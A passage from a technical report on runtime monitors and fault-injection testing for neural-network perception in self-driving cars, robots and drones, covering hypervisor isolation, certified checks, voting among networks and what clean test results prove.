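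The simulated LiDAR has a range of 100 metres, but its 32 beams are so far apart that it is certain to detect the back of a car only within about 21 metres. A LiDAR with more closely spaced beams would allow a higher speed limit.

The assumed delay of 0.01 seconds is too short. Bansal and colleagues measured worst-case computing times of 38.4 ms for the LiDAR algorithm and 9.8 ms for the comparison and the braking decision. These times exclude any wait for sensor data. The table shows how the limit changes with the delay, with D fixed at 21.1 metres.

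| Delay L | What it includes | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | The published assumption | 17.7 m/s |
| 0.048 s | The measured worst-case computing times | 17.4 m/s |
| 0.148 s | The same, plus a wait of 100 ms for the next scan | 16.7 m/s |
| 0.5 s | Several scans to confirm the obstacle, or slow brakes | 14.4 m/s |

The error in the published delay therefore hardly matters by itself. Waiting for several scans to rule out a false alarm lowers the limit much more, and so does a slippery road. If the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the limit falls to about 12.9 m/s even with the published delay.

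### Tests on recorded and simulated traffic

Bansal and colleagues first tested the detector on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving recordings. These scenes contained 98,224 human-labelled obstacles, counted frame by frame. Bansal and colleagues excluded obstacles that were too close for this LiDAR or posed no risk of collision, which left 7,565. An automatic comparison confirmed that the detector had found 7,402 of these, leaving 163 possible misses.

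The team inspected all 163 by eye. In 153 cases, they judged that the label was larger than the real obstacle or misplaced. The other 10 were successive views of one vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes. The team concluded that the detector had missed nothing.

This is good evidence that the geometric rule holds on real roads, but it is weaker than the number 7,565 suggests. The same vehicle appears in many successive frames, so the test contains far fewer independent cases. The people who judged the doubtful cases had also designed the system. The test counted only misses, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

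The second test used a driving simulator with a stationary vehicle in the car's lane. The car started at one of eight speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and at one of ten distances from the vehicle, between 10 and 100 metres. Each combination ran ten times in each of three versions, making 2,400 runs. In the first version, Apollo drove without the safety software. In the second, the car braked as hard as it could from the start, which gives the best possible result. In the third, the safety software was active, but the team removed the obstacle from the network's output.

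Below the limit of 17.71 m/s, the third version produced the same outcomes as immediate braking. It still hit the obstacle when the starting distance was too short for any car to stop. Above the limit, it had more collisions than immediate braking. The result agrees with the formula, although only three of the eight speeds (5, 10 and 15 m/s) were below the limit.

### Where the guarantee ends

The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles and those moving away from the car. Stopping from 17.71 m/s takes about 2.4 seconds, during which an obstacle approaching at 5 m/s covers 12 metres. Braking still reduces the force of any impact, but the formula no longer rules out a collision.

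Weather matters even more, because the proof assumes that every beam returns from the first solid object it hits. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a LiDAR's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, so a range of 75 metres would shrink to 7.5 metres in haze and 0.75 metres in dense fog. The algorithm also needs at least one point on the road in front of the obstacle, and on the Waymo car the nearest such point is 6.7 metres away, so the detector does not work at all in dense fog. The proof also excludes very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces and attacks that feed the LiDAR false signals.

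Only the step that separates obstacles from the road has a proof. The running system also groups points into objects and removes false detections, and a bug in either of these unproven steps could still delete a real obstacle.

The safety software responds only by braking, and it stops braking as soon as the network reports the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. If the network misses the deer, the safety software brakes. Once the network detects it, the safety software releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer, because the driving software might have chosen that collision to avoid a worse one.

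This rule is reasonable if the network's mistakes are accidental, but it leaves the two-domain design open to an attacker who controls Linux. The attacker can copy every obstacle into the network's list, so the comparison finds nothing missing, and then steer into one of them. To prevent this, the safe domain has to brake for any obstacle the car is about to hit, whether or not the network has reported it. The car will then brake more often in situations that the network was handling well.

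### Certified Control: making the network supply evidence

In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue that a monitor with its own simplified perception cannot work well enough. They want a monitor to be verifiable (small enough to prove correct), tolerant (intervening only when necessary) and sensitive (preventing collisions in a wide range of conditions). A monitor that never lets the car move is sensitive but not tolerant. To be both, a monitor needs sophisticated perception, which nobody can verify.

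In their example, LiDAR beams reflect off falling snow, so a simple monitor that brakes for every nearby reflection would keep stopping the car. If the monitor ignores scattered reflections, it may also ignore a motorcycle. Filtering out the snow properly requires an algorithm that is much harder to verify.

Perception Simplex does not refute this argument, because its guarantee excludes snow. It covers fewer conditions so that the guarantee can be proved. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the machine has to work in bad weather.

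Certified Control instead leaves the difficult interpretation to the untrusted software, which must justify its command to a small monitor with a certificate. The certificate contains the proposed action, some original sensor readings and, if necessary, an explanation of what they show. The sensor signs its readings, so the untrusted software can choose which ones to include but cannot alter or invent any. The monitor checks whether the evidence is sufficient.

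In the snow example, the untrusted software removes the reflections from snowflakes and submits the remaining LiDAR points as evidence that the lane is clear. A point 40 metres away shows that nothing blocked the beam for 40 metres. The monitor checks three conditions:

- **Distance:** every point is at least one stopping distance away.
- **Spread:** the points reach both edges of the lane and cover the required height.
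- **Density:** no gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set limit.

Suppose the largest permitted gap is 0.3 metres and a person 0.5 metres wide stands within the stopping distance. If the software includes the points that hit the person, the distance check fails. If it leaves them out, they leave a gap of about 0.5 metres and the density check fails. Made-up points would fail the signature check. A snowflake removes only a point or two, so that gap stays within the limit.

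The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that prepares the certificate, including its libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code carries out these checks. They also proved that a passing certificate rules out any obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted gaps. They used an automatic theorem prover to check the main step of this second proof for rows of up to about 100 points.

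The researchers tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale car, using falling confetti to simulate snow. The monitor let the car continue when the road behind the confetti was clear. They then made the untrusted software wrongly filter out plastic cables that represented fallen branches. The monitor found the gaps and rejected the certificate. These demonstrations did not measure error rates.

The prototype did not include the signatures, but Jackson and colleagues timed several signing methods separately. The fastest, which uses a secret shared by the sensor and the monitor, took 1.4 ms to sign and check 100 points. RSA, a widely used public-key method, took 506 ms. The shared-secret method is fast enough for a machine with a 100 ms cycle, but the sensor has to support it. The signature should also cover the time of measurement. Otherwise, an attacker could resend a genuine scan of an empty road.

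The published certificate also contains its own limits, including the largest permitted gap and the stopping distance. As with the monitor's other settings, the safe domain has to set these values itself. Otherwise, an attacker on Linux could declare a gap of 10 metres acceptable.

A second certificate covers lane markings. The untrusted software submits a camera image and curves that estimate the edges of the lane. The monitor checks that the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, then uses conventional image processing to confirm that they match markings in the image. On recordings from openpilot, an open-source driving system, the monitor caught several errors, all of which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. Jackson and colleagues had not formally verified this monitor.

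The approach produces false alarms of its own. If a bug prevents the untrusted software from preparing a good certificate, the monitor intervenes even though the road is clear. The monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it can miss a tall but very thin obstacle.

Signing sensor data makes it safer to send through Linux, but signing would not help much against the patterned umbrella if the only sensor is a camera, because the image of the umbrella is genuine. The certificate has to contain a measurement that the pattern cannot influence, such as a distance.

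### Monitoring the network itself

Many researchers try to predict the network's errors without using a second sensor. The simplest signal is the network's own confidence. A classification network usually turns its raw outputs x into scores that add up to 1:

score of class i = e^(xᵢ/T) / Σ e^(xⱼ/T)

The softmax temperature T is normally 1, which gives a top score of 0.98 for raw outputs of 6, 2 and 1. The top score can be high even when the input belongs to none of the classes the network learned. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, it chose a digit with a score between 0.95 and 1. Raising T to 3 lowers the top score in the first example from 0.98 to 0.69, and in their test it made clothing easier to separate from digits.

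Confidence scores have a more basic weakness with missed obstacles, because an undetected object has no score. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested the highest confidence score in each LiDAR frame as a warning of missed objects and found that it performed worse than guessing. They suggest this is because crowded scenes contain both more missed objects and more objects detected with high confidence.

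Other monitors check for inputs unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution inputs. Some compare simple properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. Others examine the network's activations, the values it calculates between input and output. One method records which neurons are active for each training image and raises an alarm when a new image produces a pattern it has not recorded.

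However, a network can handle an unusual image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) therefore tests three kinds of monitor together on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the intended range. The second checks the image's brightness, colour saturation, detail and edges. The third checks whether the network's internal values are within the range recorded for correct detections.

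The network made an error on about 20% of the 2,212 test images. Yatbaz and colleagues tested their monitor on recorded city driving. In about 15% of those frames, the network missed at least one road user in the area ahead. The monitor summarises the activations over four frames and can run at different sensitivities.

| Monitor | Errors it missed | Correct outputs it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Dario and colleagues: aircraft position and angles | 77% | 20% |
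| Dario and colleagues: image properties | 80% | 19% |
| Dario and colleagues: internal values | 80% | 8% |
| Dario and colleagues: all three | 52% | 39% |
| Yatbaz and colleagues: lower sensitivity | 50% | 24% |
| Yatbaz and colleagues: higher sensitivity | 5% | 76% |

Dario and colleagues published their results as shares of all images, and the figures here are recalculated from those as shares of wrong and correct outputs. The three monitors catch largely different errors, so together they catch more than any one does alone, but they also raise more false alarms.

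At the higher sensitivity, the monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues would raise about 788 alarms in 1,000 frames, of which only about 145 would be correct. A car that braked for every alarm would brake too often to drive normally. They describe the monitor as a low-overhead additional signal rather than a standalone safety mechanism, which fits these results.

Good results on damaged images can also be misleading. When Dario and colleagues added even a small amount of noise, the monitor of image properties caught every error by rejecting practically all the images, including the 68% that the network had handled correctly. The monitor of internal values caught only about 6% of the errors at the highest noise level.

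Training a monitor specifically to predict missed people works better. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) compare the detector's activations with the output of a second, general-purpose vision network. They trained the comparison on images where they knew whether the detector had missed anyone. If the two networks' descriptions of an image disagree, the monitor rejects the image.

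Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in a standard set of photographs. With the monitor set to reject 5% of the good images, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the remaining images. Three methods that detect unfamiliar inputs reached only about 65%, which is strong evidence that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute for predicting the detector's errors. The detector still missed about one person in six in the images the monitor accepted.

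The monitor helped less in other conditions. In rain, snow and fog, it raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six sets of unusual images, including bad weather, drawings and cartoons, the average rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for such images too, which contradicts its own results. The second network also adds considerable computation. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test adversarial patterns designed to fool both networks.

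Most of these monitors are also limited in the two-domain design because they need the network's activations, which only the rich domain has. An attacker on Linux can send activations from a harmless image to the safe domain. Monitors that check the aircraft's position and angles are an exception, because the safe domain can read those from its own sensors.

### Voting among several networks

Designers can also run several networks and combine their outputs, as the Pisa group proposed in 2020. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) compare three rules for deciding which objects to keep. The affirmative rule keeps an object if any network reports it, the consensus rule if at least half do, and the unanimous rule only if all do.

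For collision avoidance, the affirmative rule misses the fewest obstacles but keeps every false detection. Suppose each of three networks misses 10% of obstacles. The next table compares the results when all their misses are independent with the results when all three miss the same 5% of obstacles and their other misses are independent.

| Voting rule | Obstacles missed, independent errors | Obstacles missed, partly shared errors |
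|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Consensus | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Unanimous | 27.1% | 19.2% |

The affirmative rule cuts misses by a factor of 100 if the networks' errors are independent, but only by half if the errors are shared. Adding more networks would not help with shared errors, because voting cannot recover an obstacle that every network has missed.

Nagao and Machida turn this into two measures that designers can calculate before choosing a voting rule. For each image, the first measure is the share of objects that at least one network gets right, and the second is the share that all the networks get right. Averaged over all images, these give the best and worst reliability that any voting rule could achieve. For example, if two networks both find a person, only one finds a bicycle and neither finds a dog, the best possible result is 2/3 and the worst is 1/3. A small gap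 between the two measures means that the extra networks add little.

Errors are rarely independent in practice. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a classic software experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents had written from the same specification. On average, each program failed on 387 of a million test inputs. Majority voting among three programs reduced the average to 131. If the failures had been independent, the average would have been less than one. Many shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

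Those programs did not process images, but large models that do show similar behaviour. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three independently trained vision-language models, which answer questions about images, gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. These examples were selected, so they show that shared errors occur but not how often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two language models often agree even when both are wrong. This agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. If perception networks follow the same pattern, replacing each network with a more accurate one could make voting less useful.

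*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) measured how much it helps to check a model's answers with a different model. When vision-language models had to click on a target in an image, a second attempt by the same model repeated 64% to 83% of its errors. In a further test with a closer view of the target, the same model's second attempt caught 40% to 50% of the remaining errors, while a different model caught 68% to 78%. However, the check with a different model also flagged about twice as many answers as the same-model check did. When both checks accepted the same share of answers, using a different model lowered the error rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

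Voting among three networks also takes roughly three times as much computing time on the accelerator as running one. If all three run on Linux, an attacker who controls Linux controls every vote, even if the votes are counted in the safe domain.

A camera network and a geometric LiDAR detector have less in common than two camera networks do. A misleading pattern on an umbrella does not change the distance a laser measures. The camera network and the LiDAR detector can still fail together, for instance in dense fog, so designers should look for shared causes of failure in the surroundings as well as in the software.

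### Combining the checks in the two-domain design

| Check | Evidence it uses | Main weakness | Protection if an attacker controls Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | A separate LiDAR detector | Proof limited to clear weather and stationary obstacles | Yes, if the safe domain brakes regardless of the network's list |
| Certified Control | Signed sensor readings that Linux selects | Needs sensors that can sign their data | Yes, if Linux cannot obtain the sensor's key or change the limits |
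| Monitors of the network | Input properties, confidence or activations | Many misses or many false alarms | No, if the data comes from Linux |
| Voting | Outputs of several networks | Shared errors | No, if all the networks run on Linux |

Only the first two can support a claim that the machine will stop for a missed obstacle. Voting and monitoring the neural network can make the perception software more reliable, so the safe domain intervenes less often. They are also useful where a false alarm does little harm. For example, a warning from a monitor could slow the car, which shortens its stopping distance, while the LiDAR check still controls hard braking.

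On the tracking drone, the range finders can do the job of the LiDAR detector. Suppose the umbrella shrinks the rectangle so much that the tracking software estimates that the person is 12 metres away, while the range finder measures 4 metres. If the safe domain enforces a minimum distance of 3 metres plus the stopping distance, it does not need the network's estimate. A range finder cannot distinguish a person from a lamp post, but this doesn't matter because the drone should not hit either.

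The range finder protects the drone only in the direction the sensor points. If the sensor faces forward, an attacker can fly the drone sideways into someone the sensor has not detected. The safe domain therefore has to limit speed in every direction its own sensors do not cover, or block flight in those directions.

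## Testing with injected faults

A drone that uses a range finder to enforce a minimum distance can still fly too close, for example if the sensor's driver freezes and keeps returning the last reading. Such faults are rare in normal flight, so engineers cause them on purpose, a method called fault injection. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 recommends it for single components and for whole systems, according to *A retargetable fault injection framework for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2019). *Functional Safety with Xen, Zephyr, and Linux for Avionics, Automotive and Industrial* (Weber and Halder, 2026) lists fault injection for Xen alongside tests of each requirement and tests at the limits of the permitted input values.

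### A test plan for the tracking drone

Engineers should write down the expected reaction and the pass criterion before each test. Afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever the drone did.

The plan below uses the drone's timing. After a Linux crash, the fallback's command should reach the rotors within about 31 ms. A hang of the tracking software takes longer to detect, because the application timestamp normally changes only every 34 ms. The total for a hang is up to 89 ms, made up of a 70 ms limit on that timestamp, up to 4 ms until the next check, 10 ms for the monitor, 4 ms for the flight controller and 1 ms of computation.

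| Fault | Where to inject it | Expected reaction | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Linux kernel, while the drone is turning | Fallback holds the heading and keeps the drone level | Fallback command reaches the rotors within 31 ms |
| Hang | Tracking program or neural accelerator, with the heartbeat task still running | Fallback takes over | Fallback command reaches the rotors within 89 ms of the last new setpoint |
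| Late output | Tracking program, delayed by 50, 100 and 200 ms | Monitor rejects setpoints based on images that are too old | No setpoint above the age limit reaches the flight controller |
| Flood of messages | Both shared channels, plus any interrupts Linux can send | Safe domain keeps reading at its usual rate | No safe-domain task misses a deadline |
| Corrupted message | Shared memory: flipped bits, an old message, a slot index of 900, "not a number" | Monitor rejects the message | No bad value reaches the flight controller, and the safe domain keeps running |
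| Plausible but wrong perception | Tracking rectangle, shrunk so that the person seems far away | Monitor blocks the approach, using the range finder | Drone stays at least 3 metres from a dummy |
| Heavy memory load | All Linux cores and the accelerator, including an attack on one memory bank | Safe domain slows down but finishes on time | No safe-domain task misses a deadline |
| Device misbehaviour | Camera interface, programmed to write into the safe domain's memory | SMMU blocks the transfer | Safe domain's memory is unchanged |
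| Device misbehaviour | Range finder, frozen at 8 metres | Monitor notices the frozen reading and stops the approach | Drone stays at least 3 metres from a dummy |
| Fault in the monitor | Monitor task: stopped, or altered to accept every command | A separate watchdog detects it and brings the drone down safely | Drone lands under control without the monitor's help |

Each fault should be injected both briefly and persistently, because the right reaction can differ. Yen and colleagues make this distinction for messages between a robot's domains. Their design drops a single corrupted message and retries, but stops the robot safely if the corruption persists. It also retries after a short loss of messages, but the separate safety partition overrides the controller if the loss is long. A drone cannot simply cut power, so it would hover or land instead.

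The moment of injection also matters, because the delay depends on where the fault falls in the 4 ms and 10 ms cycles. The drone's builders crashed Linux in flight only once. Crashing it a few hundred times at random moments would show much better how the delay varies. Most of those crashes can happen on a test bench with the propellers removed.

A drone that switched to hovering at every small irregularity would pass most of the planned tests, so the engineers have to repeat the same flights without faults and count how often the monitor switches the drone to hovering.

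The test in the last row is the hardest to pass, because a monitor altered to accept every command still runs on time and sends a normal heartbeat. A challenge-response check can catch this fault. Another component sends the monitor a test input and checks that the correct answer arrives by a deadline. For the pendulum, the input could be a made-up state with an instability index of 1.06, for which the correct answer is "switch". Fu and colleagues use such a protocol between the main driving chip and the separate safety controller, because it covers memory and processor faults as well as a loss of response. On a single chip, the component that sends the test inputs shares the monitor's processor, so it may fail at the same time.

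### The rover in the corridor

The rover tests are the most complete published tests of the two-domain design. Nesti and colleagues ran the rover in a laboratory corridor, on a course of about 20 metres with one right and one left turn.

They first tested only the front safety zones, at the highest speed. They replaced the network's output with a constant command close to the rover's maximum of about 3 m/s and sent the rover towards a wall. The safe domain lowered the permitted speed in steps as the wall came closer, and the rover stopped in front of it. The measured speed fell more slowly than the commanded speed, so the zones need a margin.

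In the second test, someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover while the network was driving. The monitor issued a stop command within the LiDAR's 100 ms period, but the rover still needs room to brake. Under the braking assumptions used earlier for the zones, it needs about 0.35 metres to stop from the network's normal top speed of 1 m/s, and 2.55 metres from 3 m/s. The rover would hit a box that landed closer than that, even if the monitor issued the command on time.

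The third test simulated an attack. The builders had given the Linux side an extra input that multiplied the network's speed command by a factor an outside user could set over the internet. With a factor of 2, the network could command up to 2 m/s. The rover completed the course without a safety stop. The safe domain limited its speed in both bends and on the straight, where the rover swerved from side to side and came too close to the walls. Nesti and colleagues think it swerved because the network had never driven that fast in training.

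The result is mildly reassuring about the side zones. The paper had justified their size by the network's limit of 1 m/s, and the rover didn't hit a wall even when the attack broke that limit. But the paper reports a single run, and an attacker could request 3 m/s.

The attack provides almost no evidence about the hypervisor. Nesti and colleagues write that it "might not be a proper cyber-attack". It used an input that the builders had installed for the purpose, and it involved no attempt to write to the safe domain's memory, overload the shared buffers or exploit a flaw in the hypervisor. The run would probably have looked the same if the network and the monitor had been two ordinary programs on one copy of Linux.

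The attack changed only the size of the speed command. A real intruder could also control the steering or command the rover to reverse. The monitor's three distances cover only the front and the two front corners. Nesti and colleagues say the rover was only allowed to move forward, but they report no test in which Linux commanded anything else.

The pendulum test was simpler. A strong push brought the rod close to instability under the network's control, the monitor switched to the fallback, and the network resumed control once the rod was steady. This tested the switching rule against an external disturbance, with all the software working.

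### Faults inside the hypervisor

If the hypervisor itself fails, the monitor and the fallback may fail with it. *Certify the Uncertified* tested this on the Jailhouse hypervisor with a Banana Pi, a small board with two processor cores. Linux ran on one core and FreeRTOS on the other, with about twenty small tasks that blinked a light, exchanged messages and did arithmetic.

About a dozen lines of code added to Jailhouse flipped random bits in processor registers to imitate brief hardware faults. The flips occurred when Jailhouse entered the function that handles traps or the one that handles requests from the virtual machines. The code changed one register in every 100 calls at medium intensity and several registers in every 50 calls at high intensity. Each test lasted one minute.

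| Intensity and target | Outcome |
|---|---|
| High, calls from Linux's core | Jailhouse reported invalid arguments and did not create Linux's virtual machine |
| High, calls from FreeRTOS's core | Jailhouse created the virtual machine and listed it as running, but FreeRTOS did nothing |
| Medium, traps on FreeRTOS's core | FreeRTOS ran normally in most tests. In about 30%, the whole system crashed. In a few, only FreeRTOS stopped |

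The refusal in the first row is correct. The second row is more worrying, because an operator who relied on Jailhouse's status display would believe that a dead safe domain was running. A drone should therefore take off only after the safe domain itself responds to a challenge.

The 30% figure estimates how often a minute of repeated faults in this part of Jailhouse brings down both domains. It doesn't estimate how often a drone in use would fail, because real hardware faults are far rarer than one in every 100 calls. The paper doesn't state the number of tests, so the estimate is hard to judge. If 3 of 10 tests ended in a crash, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, while 300 of 1,000 would narrow the range to between 27% and 33%. The tests also used Jailhouse version 0.12, from 2020, on an older type of Arm processor.

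In a later, larger campaign, *COSMOS* (Cinque, Cotroneo and colleagues, 2025) tested KVM, Xen and Jailhouse by running each hypervisor inside a virtual machine, which allowed hardware faults to be injected without changing the hypervisor's code. A "non-negligible" share of the faults did not lead to a clean stop. The hypervisors also differed notably in how well they logged failures and kept them from spreading. A clean stop is easier to handle on a drone with a second chip, which can detect that the hypervisor's output has stopped and take over. A hypervisor that keeps running in a damaged state may go on sending commands to the rotors.

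Bit flips imitate failing hardware, but an attacker on Linux would more likely send the hypervisor requests it was not designed to handle. *Separation kernel robustness testing* describes tests that called the XtratuM hypervisor's functions with faulty data, on a processor used in spacecraft. The tests exposed several vulnerabilities. The rover's simulated attack did not include such tests, but a team could add them with little effort because the functions that a virtual machine can call form a known list.

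*Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* points out that standards name the high-level requirements for isolation, but evaluators lack precise guidelines on what to test and how. Fu and colleagues' list of hypervisor faults is a starting point. It includes a stuck scheduler, virtual machines running at the wrong time and a failure of the address-translation hardware.

### Testing the safety mechanism on the NXP BlueBox

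The chip maker NXP and its partners have tested a similar design with a complete self-driving system, Baidu's Apollo, as Bijlsma, Buriachevskyi and colleagues report in *A Distributed Safety Mechanism using Middleware and Hypervisors for Autonomous Vehicles*. They ran Apollo on an NXP BlueBox, a prototype car computer with several chips, and connected it to a driving simulator. Xen separated the software modules and silenced any that failed.

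The safety mechanism has three layers, which monitor the driving functions, the chips they run on and the vehicle as a whole. It also checks itself during operation by running self-tests, exchanging challenges and responses, and injecting faults into its own parts to test whether it still detects them. Injecting faults can reveal a broken fault detector that might otherwise go unnoticed until the first real fault.

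In the experiments, the mechanism detected the injected faults and stopped the simulated car safely when necessary. Fu and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the mechanism, describe these as proof-of-concept experiments with single faults. The experiments therefore show that the mechanism can work, but not what share of faults it catches. Fu and colleagues then used model checking to cover combinations of faults and found, in the safety mechanism's own logic, the deadlock described earlier.

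Two related projects used NXP hardware. The 2019 fault-injection framework lets engineers inject faults into running software through the debugging connection that many chips already have, without modifying the software. Tests on three BlueBox set-ups confirmed some safety properties and revealed shortcomings. In a later demonstration, NXP and the software company RTI ran Autoware's automated valet parking with a safety checker on a separate real-time core, and injected software crashes, power loss and network loss.

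All three of those faults make a component go silent. NXP's design also has a mechanism for a component that keeps sending bad data. The checker activates another sender with higher priority, and the receiver then ignores the faulty one. This works only if the checker detects the bad data. It can detect values outside their limits and late messages, but it would miss a false report of an empty road that looked plausible.

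### How much a clean run proves

Most of these tests ended without a failure, and engineers need to know how much that rules out. Suppose each of n independent trials fails with probability p. The probability that all of them succeed is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It is accurate for n above about 30. For a single trial, the exact formula gives 95%.

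The pendulum's longest exchange with Linux took 3.976 ms in 10,000 samples, so none exceeded the 4 ms period. The upper bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03% of cycles. At 250 cycles a second, the pendulum runs 900,000 cycles an hour, so the result is compatible with up to 270 misses an hour. The same calculation for other tests gives:

| Clean result | Trials | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Drone: fallback took over after Linux crashed | 1 | 95% of crashes |
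| Rover: every cycle finished within 100 ms | 3,000 | 36 an hour |
| Pendulum: every exchange finished within 4 ms | 10,000 | 270 an hour |
| Drone: every setpoint delay below 10 ms | About 106,000 | 3 an hour |
| Yen and colleagues' robot arm: no timing error above 50 microseconds | About 1.2 million | 18 an hour |

The robot arm's bound is higher than the drone's despite many more trials, because its test lasted 10 minutes and the drone's lasted an hour. When no misses occur, the bound on misses per hour depends only on the test's duration, and is 3/T for a test of T hours. Showing a rate below one miss in 10,000 hours would take 30,000 hours without a miss, or about 3.4 years of continuous running. Timing analysis is therefore more practical than testing alone for the safe domain's deadlines.

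A late answer on the pendulum is harmless because the monitor then uses the fallback. For fault injection, the same rule gives an upper bound on the share of faults that the monitor misses. If it detects all of 300 independent faults, engineers can claim that it catches at least 99% of faults of that kind. After a failure, they have to repair the system and restart the count from zero, because the earlier clean runs tested different software.

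### Why real samples are not independent

The formula assumes that each trial is an independent sample of the conditions the machine will meet. Successive control cycles are far from independent because they share the same chip temperature, clock speed, background programs and cache contents. Forty seconds of pendulum cycles will not include a maintenance job that Linux runs once an hour, or show the effect of a slow memory leak that matters only after a day.

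Statisticians correct for such groups of similar samples with an effective sample size. If the samples come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between samples in the same group, then:

n(effective) = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the 10,000 cycles came from 100 separate runs of 100 cycles, with a correlation of 0.1 between cycles in the same run, the effective number of cycles would be 10,000 / 10.9, or about 917. The bound would rise from 0.03% to 0.33%, or from 270 misses an hour to about 2,900. If start-up conditions completely determined the results, all cycles after one start-up would count as a single trial. Restarting the machine many times, at different temperatures and under different loads, therefore adds more evidence than letting one run continue.

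Random trials can also miss the rare combinations of fault and traffic that cause accidents. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* presents DriveFI, a tool that uses machine learning to choose which faults to inject and in which situations. On driving software from Nvidia and Baidu, DriveFI found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none. By the 3/n rule, those weeks of random tests would have looked like strong evidence of safety. They showed that a random fault rarely causes an accident, but not that the software is safe from an attacker who chooses faults deliberately.

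### Small networks in the tests, large ones in the field

The pendulum and rover tests used only tiny networks. The larger one, the rover's, has 10,702 parameters. Both networks run on ordinary processor cores, so neither test includes a GPU or another accelerator that competes with the safe domain for memory. The rover uses its camera only to read the QR code at the end of the course, and failing to read it is not comparable to missing a pedestrian.

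The drone is the only one of the Pisa group's three prototypes that runs a large vision network on an accelerator. Its fault test crashed Linux but did not corrupt the network's output, so it tested the response to missing output but not to an incorrect bounding box.

Tests with larger systems cover other parts of the problem. Belluardo and colleagues split Apollo, with its GPU-based perception, between Linux and Erika, but they measured only delays and had no fallback to test. The Perception Simplex simulations deleted obstacles from Apollo's output but had no hypervisor between the domains. The BlueBox experiments combined Apollo with Xen, but ran on several chips and in a simulator.

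Newer work has not closed the gap. In 2026, Yen and colleagues replayed the load of a real robot's perception software while an arm ran at 1,000 cycles a second. Partitioning cut the largest timing error from 321.5 to 32.8 microseconds, which is good evidence about interference, but they injected no faults. As future work, Nesti and colleagues list accelerated networks and tests that feed simulated sensor data to a real vehicle.

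A convincing test of the full design would inject several faults at once on the final board. The drone would run its large detection network on the accelerator while hostile programs on Linux's cores overload the memory and an altered tracking program reports the dummy as far away. The test would pass if the range finder's readings still reached the monitor on time and the monitor stopped the drone 3 metres from the dummy. The test plan lists each of these conditions in a separate row, but a monitor that passes them one at a time may still be too slow when they occur together.

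## What isolation does and does not allow a safety case to claim

A drone that stops 3 metres from a dummy while several faults occur at once has passed one demanding test. To get permission to fly near people, its builders have to argue from such results to a general claim of safety. For the two-domain design, the argument is:

1. The hypervisor keeps the two domains separate.
2. The safe domain meets its deadlines.
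3. The monitor detects every relevant hazard in time.
4. The fallback controller can recover from the state in which it takes over.
5. Therefore, the neural network does not need certification.

The hypervisor supports the claim of separation and part of the claim about deadlines, but not the claims about detection and recovery. The conclusion about the network depends on all four claims.

### Separation and deadlines

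Engineers can cite the hypervisor's configuration, and tests in which Linux attempts forbidden accesses, as evidence that the two domains are separated. They also need evidence about the hypervisor itself, because a fault inside it can stop both domains, as happened in about 30% of the medium-intensity tests in *Certify the Uncertified*.

To help the safe domain meet its deadlines, the hypervisor can reserve a core for it and divide the shared cache. These measures do not establish how long the monitor takes in the worst case or whether the schedule leaves enough time for every task. Those claims need timing analysis and measurements on the finished board, and they hold only under stated conditions. For example, the builders might claim that the monitor finishes within 1 ms as long as the accelerator's memory traffic stays below a certain limit.

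*Reasoning About the Reliability of Multi-version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* (Burns and Littlewood, 2010) proposes an argument about meeting deadlines that suits this design. One version of the software has every feature and rarely misses a deadline. The other is restricted so that engineers can analyse its code and argue that it never misses one. Linux can serve as the first version and the safe domain as the second, if the safe domain's software is simple enough to analyse. The pendulum's software probably is, but the rover's Ubuntu is not.

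### Two aircraft monitors that followed their rules

The claim about detection is harder to support, because a monitor can run perfectly and still check the wrong thing. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes two aircraft incidents of this kind.

On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty. Other tanks still held plenty of fuel, but the computer controlling the pumps could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could warn when they were low, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed, and the one controlling the pumps was still classed as healthy. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam.

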